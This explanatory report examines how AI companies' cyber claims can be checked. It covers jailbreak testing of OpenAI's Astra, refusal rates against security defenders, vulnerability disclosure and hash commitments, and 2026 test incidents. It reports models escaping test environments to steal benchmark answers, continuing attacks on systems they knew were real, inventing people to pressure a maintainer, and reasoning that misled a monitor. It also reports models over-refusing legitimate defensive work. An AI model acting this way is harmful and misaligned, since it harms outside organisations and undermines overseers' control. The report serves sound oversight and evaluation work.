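The figure for Astra is most like an antivirus product's detection rate on known samples. That rate helps to compare versions and notice when an old weakness has returned, but it can be a poor guide to unfamiliar threats, as VirIT eXplorer PRO's perfect WildList score was. Virus Bulletin at least chose the unfamiliar samples itself, whereas the company making the claim about Astra created the requests, ran the test and judged the answers.

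OpenAI let outsiders attack Astra with its safeguards on. Four private organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name in its account, looked for jailbreaks and received feedback from different parts of the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it reduces the model's ability. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

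This is stronger evidence than the refusal rate because the testers could adapt. But OpenAI lists no AISI test of Astra's cyber safeguards. Both AISI's pre-release study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), and the Zero Energy tests ran without the software that blocks harmful cyber activity. It is therefore unclear whether Astra's safeguards would have withstood the team that repeatedly got through GPT-5.6's within hours.

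### The cost of turning defenders away

When a safeguard refuses a legitimate defender, that is a false positive. A test like OpenAI's doesn't measure these errors, so a model that refused every question about hacking would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the cyber requests. It says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

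The most detailed public figures on how often AI models refuse to help defenders come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open model, 6.6%.

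The models refused most often on some of the most important work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading system logs. They turned down students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because the models had learned to associate such statements with deception.

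Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the share of outright refusals was lower. The three models date from 2024, and the figures are weak evidence of how often current models refuse defenders. The method is still useful because it measures how often models refuse real requests from people whose purpose is known. The researchers recommend that safety tests report this as a false positive rate.

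OpenAI's recent figures are harder to interpret. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those for earlier models, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that activity was actually harmful. It warned of more friction for harmless users and let them retry blocked requests on less capable models. On a set of difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 94.8% for biology. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate alongside these detection rates.

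Even a monitor with a low false positive rate could block many legitimate requests. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cyber requests are malicious. A monitor that catches 80.6% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block about 81 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones.

OpenAI published how often Astra completed defensive tasks with its ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the version for approved security professionals.

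| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A security engineer without special access would therefore get almost no help from Astra with the first task, although the model can usually do it. Whether that is a false positive depends on what OpenAI intends the safeguards to block. The engineer would see them as blocking legitimate work, while OpenAI would see them as correctly withholding a risky ability from someone it hasn't vetted. Antivirus laboratories have a similar difficulty with "potentially unwanted" programs.

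OpenAI's advisers argued that much authorised research should stay generally available if people limit it to their own systems, open-source software or laboratories, and the results are mainly useful for defence. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its technical content. A company would weigh how much the answer would help an attack against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. People would still disagree about which requests to refuse, but outsiders could examine the company's choice more easily.

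### What a useful result would include

One outside test of Astra measured both how often its safeguards missed harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones, though it concerned biology rather than cyber capabilities. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, ran the test with Astra's safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra blocked more harmful requests, but it also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones.

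A cyber result should report both rates too, along with further details because attackers adapt. Neither of the best-known public results includes all of those details.

| What readers need to know | AISI's test of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's 91.5% for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test cover the product on sale? | Not confirmed for the final safeguards | No, only the model without its monitors |
| Who supplied the harmful requests? | OpenAI | Attacker models run by OpenAI |
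| Could the attackers adapt? | Yes | No |
| How much effort did they need? | Six hours of expert work | Not applicable to a fixed set of requests |
| Did the same testers try again after the fixes? | They could not verify the final version | Not applicable |
| How many legitimate requests did the safeguards block? | Not reported | Not reported for the same test |

How hard testers tried matters especially when they find no jailbreak, because finding none in an afternoon means much less than finding none after several experts have spent a month trying. Readers also need to know what inside information the testers had, and whether a jailbroken model could still do difficult work or only give crude answers.

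The testers could publish their results without revealing how any jailbreak works. They might report, for example, that four experts spent 200 hours on the released version and found two universal jailbreaks, and that after the company fixed those, the experts needed another 150 hours to find a third. They would also report the share of legitimate requests that the same version refused. They would date the results because a company can change its safeguards at any time.

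OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Shared ratings would make it easier to compare one company's "serious" jailbreak with another's, provided that outsiders can check how the companies apply the ratings.

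## How can a claim be checked when its evidence must stay secret?

The best evidence that a model has found a zero-day is a full description of the flaw, which other experts can check. Until the software's maker fixes the flaw, publishing that description also helps attackers. If the AI company withholds it, the public has only the company's word. Companies have tried several substitutes for publication, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

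### Telling the maker first

Security researchers had this problem long before AI companies did. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which has four steps:

1. The finder privately sends a report to the software's maintainers, usually with a way to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainers check the report, judge how serious the flaw is and write a repair, called a patch.
3. They release the patch, often with an entry in the public CVE catalogue, and users install it.
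4. The finder publishes the details after the patch is out or when a deadline passes. Ninety days is a common limit.

The deadline stops maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely, but publishing before a patch exists puts users at risk. Some risk remains after the patch is released, because attackers can study it to work out what it fixed, and many people install updates late.

Coordinated disclosure only postpones outside checking, so it suits a finder with a few flaws to report. Anthropic had far more. In April it claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days; by then its contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, gives later figures.

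| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

These figures cover only open-source software. They also combine the flaws Mythos Preview found with those Anthropic's other models found, so they don't show how many came from Mythos Preview.

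The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. As with the first 198 reports, Anthropic prioritized the flaws that looked most serious, so that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 findings. The 94% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of one batch from Anthropic's scanning service as vulnerabilities.

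Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers instead of through the firms, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainers replied. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had issued patches for about one report in eight.

The public could examine even fewer. The dashboard counted 230 CVE records but listed only 95, each with the program's name and the type of flaw. Anthropic withholds such details until a flaw's disclosure period ends.

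### What a published hash proves

Anthropic publishes a hash of the details, called a commitment, for many of the flaws it can't yet describe. Antivirus testers use hashes to identify files, but a hash can also show that a document existed before anyone else was allowed to read it.

Suppose a company writes a report about a flaw on 1 March and publishes only the report's hash. In September, when a patch is available, it publishes the report itself. Anyone can then calculate the report's hash and compare it with the one from March. If the two hashes match, the company had exactly this text in March.

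Changing a single letter would have produced a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, "hello" gives a hash that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

Outsiders can't work out the report from its hash, but they can test guesses. If the report said only "There is a flaw in program X", someone could hash that sentence with the name of every well-known program and look for a match. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the report before hashing it, and to reveal both later.

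The hashes would match even if the report were wrong. A company can commit to a report in which it describes a nonexistent flaw or calls a harmless bug critical. The match also doesn't show whether a model or an engineer found the flaw.

A dishonest company could commit to a thousand guesses and reveal only the ten that turned out right, much as an AI developer could publish only the best of many private Chatbot Arena scores. A complete list of commitments exposes this, because the other 990 stay on it unrevealed. Anthropic keeps such a list, which had 7,349 hashes on 2 November. If it withdraws an entry, it leaves the hash on the list and marks it as withdrawn.

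Anthropic's list of hashes has two weaknesses. The date beside each hash comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so a sceptic should trust only the date an outsider saved a copy. Anthropic also publishes hashes only for flaws it has reported or plans to report, which leaves about four in five of its 37,966 possible flaws without one. Publishing the details of those flaws later couldn't prove what the company knew in 2026.

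### An attack that anyone could run

Sometimes a company can publish everything immediately. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a method of making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

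Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, which cuts the number of steps needed to break one to about its square root. For example, breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴.

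The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this claim was easy to check because the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Anthropic could therefore release the code and let anyone test whether it recovered keys and forged signatures. The designers withdrew HAWK within days, according to the security vendor QuNu Labs (2026). They had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong confirmation. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also treats the weakness as real, even though some of the designers worked there.

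Anthropic announced a second result on the same day, a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Green considers a speed-up like this harder to check than an attack that visibly succeeds. A computer can verify a formal proof of the speed-up, but human experts often still have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

Publishing the HAWK attack posed almost no risk to the public, because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. The flaws people worry about most are usually in systems already in use.

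### A weakness with no name

A weakness in cryptography already in use is much harder to disclose. Thousands of products may rely on the same algorithm, so no single maintainer can fix them all with a patch. Replacing the algorithm can take years, and a 90-day disclosure deadline would be far too short. Britain's timetable for moving its highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, runs to the end of 2030.

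In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken widely used encryption. Some were about research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards, that Anthropic had shared privately with several cryptographers on 16 November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that people on social media falsely claimed that RSA, an older and very common encryption method, had been broken.

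Some of the cryptographers who had seen the results belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the group's launch on 29 November. A day later, Anthropic released its papers and the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group concluded that, against current standards, the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks.

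The attack still matters to theorists because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly as keys get longer. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of length n and a new one takes n¹⁰⁰. At n = 100, the old attack needs about 10³⁰ steps and the new one needs 10²⁰⁰. The new attack needs fewer steps only once n reaches about 1,000.

Once the papers were public, other experts could judge the danger too. Ryan (2026), writing for the security company Trail of Bits, explained on 1 December in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results didn't break lattice-based cryptography.

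Publication also lets other experts find mistakes. In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the same family of standards. Within eight days, two cryptographers had independently found an error that Chen couldn't repair.

On 2 December, America's National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. They didn't disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or the algorithms involved, so the public cannot check their claims.

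Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards or break them completely. The lattice papers also describe an "attack", which shows how wide that range is. The statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, each discovery would be some evidence for the other.

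The main outside support comes from the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

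This is meaningful evidence that the discovery isn't just marketing, because the NCSC has expert staff and would be embarrassed if the claim proved false. But outsiders can't tell whether the NCSC's own mathematicians checked the work or whether it relied on the NSA. The NCSC also wants organisations to replace old cryptography, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that its deadlines "aren't optional".

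Further evidence comes from the companies' plans to replace their cryptography, which both moved up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing this sooner is expensive, so they probably take the weaknesses seriously, although fear of what later models might find would also be a reason to hurry.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which secrecy itself caused harm. The NSA called for immediate upgrades, while a joint statement from US agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. A US official eventually told reporters that people didn't need to hoard food.

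### The espionage report

Evidence of a real attack by criminals or spies raises a different problem, because much of it concerns the victims. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the hashes of their files. Security companies routinely publish them so that other defenders can check their own records for the same traces. Without these indicators, outsiders couldn't confirm that the campaign had happened as described, let alone determine how much of it the model had carried out.

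Anthropic gave a partial answer in its report. It said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could compare its account with their own evidence. It also said the attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which would have made file hashes less useful. And it admitted that Claude had sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, which is some evidence that the report wasn't written as marketing.

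The complaint is still fair. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' names, but publishing the address of an abandoned server usually doesn't carry the danger of publishing an unrepaired flaw. Even so, indicators such as server addresses would not have been enough to verify the 80–90% figure. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's records of the attackers' sessions with Claude.

### Showing the evidence to someone who wants to disagree

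Antivirus laboratories also have evidence they don't want to publish, since their samples are working malware. They show a vendor the samples its product missed and let the vendor dispute them, as AV-Comparatives did in the test where it accepted 25 of 38 disputes. Vendors have the skill and motive to find mistakes, and they can check the files without the public seeing them.

Letting vendors dispute results catches only mistakes that hurt them, because a vendor has no reason to report a corrupted file that earned its product undeserved credit. AMTSO's rules also allow a laboratory to offer disputes to some vendors and not others.

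Software maintainers, like the vendor, know the code, can test a reported flaw and would often prefer the report to be wrong. This bias can lead them to call a serious flaw minor, but it also makes their confirmation of a flaw more convincing. Deployed cryptography has no obvious equivalent to these maintainers. Its designers could examine an attack in confidence, but the companies haven't said whether they asked any of them to do so.

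### Ranking the substitutes

| Substitute for immediate publication | What it can establish | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Whether the claim is true, once experts can check the details | That the company will eventually publish them |
| Confirmation by the affected party | That the flaw is real | The party's view of how serious it is |
| Confidential government check | That officials who know the details consider the finding valid | What they checked, how well, and why they spoke |
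| Commitment | That a particular document existed by a certain date | Whether anything in the document is true |

Delayed publication ranks first because it eventually leaves the least to take on trust, but it establishes nothing until the evidence is published. Confirmation by the affected party usually ranks above a government check because the party has a reason to dispute the claim and often produces a patch that others can examine. A government check could rank higher if the government published its methods and named what it had tested.

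Governments may soon do more of this checking. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering whether to require AI companies to submit significant cryptographic findings to it first. Officials would then see the evidence early, but the public could have only the agency's verdict to rely on if the agency kept the findings secret.

A commitment is weak by itself, but it makes delayed publication more trustworthy because the company can't change its claim before publication without detection. The joint statement of 5 December contained no hash. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have published a hash of their findings without naming an algorithm, and readers could later have checked whether the weaknesses were as serious as the companies had believed.

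## Can dangerous abilities be tested without harming others?

Keeping a test's findings secret can stop them from helping attackers, but the test itself can also put people at risk. Antivirus vendors and testers argued about this in 2006, when the American magazine Consumer Reports tested how well antivirus products stopped viruses that their makers had never seen. The magazine worked with a consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, which altered known viruses to produce about 5,500 new variants. The testers tried the products on these variants in a laboratory.

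Antivirus companies protested that a new virus might escape through an accident or theft and then threaten the public like any other. They also thought criminals already wrote more than enough new malware for any test. The testers argued that a product could recognise every known virus and still fail against new ones, and that only new samples would show this.

The testers were right that known samples can make a product look better than it is, but they didn't need to create viruses to avoid the problem. A laboratory can stop updating a product on a certain date and test it on malware that criminals release afterwards. Those samples are new to the product but already in circulation, so the test adds little danger. The test's weakness is that customers normally use an updated product. OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws for testing GPT-6 Astra relied on the same idea.

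AMTSO, the joint body of vendors and testers, mostly sided with the protesters. The first of its 2008 principles was that testing must not endanger the public. According to Seltzer (2008), in *Standards Come to Anti-malware Testing*, AMTSO's guidance told testers not to create new malware for a test and to guard against malware escaping, but let them modify existing malware. Consumer Reports had used modified viruses, so the rule didn't clearly settle the dispute. In 2009 AMTSO published a separate paper on the subject, *Issues Involved in Creation of Samples*.

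Internet access was another difficulty because antivirus products increasingly depended on frequent updates, but an infected test computer with a live connection could attack other people's machines. One solution AMTSO accepted was a fake internet, nicknamed a "Truman box" after the film whose hero doesn't know that his town is a television set. In 2026, several AI models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

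### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that the models stole confidential information. Willison (2026) writes that the aim was to get the solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was running, so the break-in was an attempt to cheat.

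The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems.

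All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks in an environment built by Irregular, the private testing company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

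The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that its automated search overlooked a set of transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR's planned investigation. By the time of the assessment, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
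|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records; recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, including a security company | Entered the security company's database; maintained in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation |
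| Internal research model | One company, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into the company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Broke in after failing to find a way to abort its task |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but the review relied on a model to detect other models' misconduct. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

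The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own that July. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

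AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Before publishing its report, AISI reported the activity to GitHub, which hosted the project, worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties.

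The details are hard to reconcile with a stunt to show off the companies' new models, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected. AISI has no model to sell, and it says GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken the platform's rules. Anthropic admitted that a model under its control had exposed other people's data, and later published the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders could examine it.

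### How often it happened

Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of seeing no incident, so a clean record at a small laboratory is weak evidence of safety. The risk also varies with the task, since four of the six runs used the same one.

AISI's rate was far higher, at 10 of 122 runs, but it isn't comparable with Anthropic's. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a connection might have been possible. Nine of AISI's 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

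AISI's runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the first agent's accounts. The one-in-five figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in a fresh test.

### Why instructions weren't enough

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how reliably models act as intended. The models had been misinformed about their network connection and had mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. If that were the whole explanation, accurate instructions and a properly configured network would remove most of the danger.

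Anthropic later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying what it was doing.

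Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clear limits are therefore worth stating, but testers can't depend on a model to obey them, especially a new one whose behaviour they don't yet know.

AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

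*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but tests of other companies' models produced similar results. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

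When Anthropic re-created a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These were simulations, and the models may have recognised this, so the percentages may not apply to real systems. Even a much lower rate would be too high for a laboratory that runs thousands of tests on a live connection.

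The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Realism and containment

A test in a sealed environment can underestimate the danger a model poses, because real attackers can download tools and look up information as they work. A model that fails without an internet connection might have succeeded with a single freely available tool. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason.

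A connection can also make test results unreliable if models use it to search for the answers, as OpenAI's models did with their benchmark and some models did in CAISI's earlier tests.

Sealing the test environment doesn't remove the danger, as OpenAI's models have got out of a sealed one. Testers in an antivirus laboratory can analyse a virus and choose suitable precautions because it follows its author's program, but an AI agent looks for its own route to a goal. It may defeat the precautions with the same hacking skills that testers want to measure. Testers also have to choose precautions before they know how capable the model is.

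Testers can compromise between an open internet connection and none by copying useful tools and manuals into the simulated network, permitting only certain connections, or building a convincing fake internet. They could also have the model attack a real organisation with its permission, as human penetration testers do, though few organisations would want to be the first target of an untested model. Making tests hard enough is already expensive, and each option adds to that cost and to the work testers must fit into the short periods before a release.

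AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August, with support from the NCSC:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Under the August plan, staff have to justify a connection instead of providing one by default.
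- It introduced monitoring that watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The plan included checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

AISI described this as the first phase of the work and said it could resume most, but not all, of its testing. In August, it had also said that it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed, and that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

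Live monitoring should help most with detection, which was the slow part of AISI's response. OpenAI plans to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by its most capable unreleased models. That would be a large improvement for runs like Anthropic's, which lasted 10 to 34 hours, but it might still be too late for some victims. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published was available for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

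Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company already knew what it was looking for, so these results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviour. Testers measuring a model's ability have to switch those safeguards off, so they need separate controls that let it attack only the simulated network.

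### The argument over online tests

Software companies have kept dangerous programs in isolated test environments for a generation. The incidents led some of them to question whether isolation still works for AI, and they reached different conclusions. Anthropic halted tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic also called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of tests against their risks.

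Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". In the article, which Claims Journal republished, he and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular is working with other companies on new standards for such tests. It has a commercial reason to want realistic tests to continue, because it sells them and its own misconfigurations had exposed outsiders.

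Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, thought it was too late to go back, because companies were already testing models on the internet, "intentionally or not". But past accidents don't justify future risks to people who never agreed to take part. Lahav's argument is stronger because it is about something that isolated tests may fail to measure. Still, it supports live access only where a copy or simulation would give a misleading result. AISI connected its agents so that they could download tools, which doesn't seem to meet that standard.

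### The risk of letting outsiders in

Giving outsiders access to a model can also endanger the public if someone steals the model or learns how to remove its safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a May report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to different threats.

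Even a tester who can only send requests to the model poses some risk. An intruder with the same access could look for jailbreaks, which the report rates as a high risk, or use the model's answers to train a copy, which it rates as medium. Someone who can read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could steal the model. Permission to change the weights is the most dangerous access, because an attacker could remove safeguards or add hidden behaviour.

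The tester's own files are also a target. Test results can reveal a model's known weaknesses, so Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high. As an example of a model leak, they cite Meta's LLaMA, which ended up in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023.

The report mostly recommends ordinary security practices. Companies should vet testers and give them only the access they need, through accounts that expire automatically. Both sides should agree in advance how to report a breach. The report also recommends that developers review testers' queries for suspicious patterns. This could expose a thief, but it would also let a company watch how outsiders are examining its model.

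The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The report treats outside testing as essential and argues against blanket restrictions, even though Google's support for the project might be a reason to suspect a bias towards protecting developers' secrets. Its larger limitation is that it concentrates on thieves and careless people and only briefly mentions misbehaving models, which two months later caused the most serious known incidents. The joint security standards it recommends might have caught the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, but would probably not have stopped AISI from opening a connection on purpose.

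### Who can credibly run such tests?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI are among the most experienced testers of AI models, and all were involved in tests that reached outsiders. Neither expertise in hacking nor independence from the company that made a model is therefore enough to show that a tester can contain it. Better evidence would be a description of the tester's network controls, proof that someone can stop a run in progress, and complete records that another organisation can inspect.

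A tester's willingness to look for its own failures also matters. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, and only after deciding to search old records and share them with METR. A tester that reports no incidents may have contained its models well, or may never have checked. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there might be victims nobody knows about.

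These requirements favour large organisations with their own security teams. University researchers and small companies could still write tasks and analyse results while a better-protected organisation hosts the tests. But if only a few organisations can host them, companies' claims will get fewer independent checks, and important models could go untested if even one host pauses its work.

That may already have happened. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, during AISI's pause, without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The pause can't fully explain this, because AISI studied GPT-6 Astra in simulations before OpenAI released it the same month.

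METR's investigation of Anthropic is an early example of one tester checking another's work. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

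## Who gives the testers of AI models their access, money and mandate?

Testing an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, usually requires the developer's consent. AISI studied GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's consent, and METR is examining Anthropic's records under an agreement with the company. Antivirus laboratories also depend on the companies whose products they test, but mostly for money.

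### How antivirus laboratories earn a living

Because laboratories give away many of their reports, much of their income comes from vendors. A vendor may pay to enter a public test, as vendors do for Virus Bulletin's VB100 certificate. It may commission a private test, as CrowdStrike did from NSS Labs, to find weaknesses or get figures for its advertising. If its product wins an award, it may also pay to license the award's logo.

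A laboratory that sells vendors licences to advertise its awards earns more by giving more awards. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 products and charges each vendor a hypothetical €10,000 to take part and another €10,000 to advertise an award. If 10 products win awards and their vendors all buy licences, the laboratory earns €300,000. If it lowers the threshold so that 18 products win, it earns €380,000 without falsifying any scores.

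Entry fees influence testers more slowly, because a vendor that dislikes its score can pay a different tester next year. In a commissioned test, the vendor may also choose the rival products, the kinds of attack, and whether anyone else sees the result.

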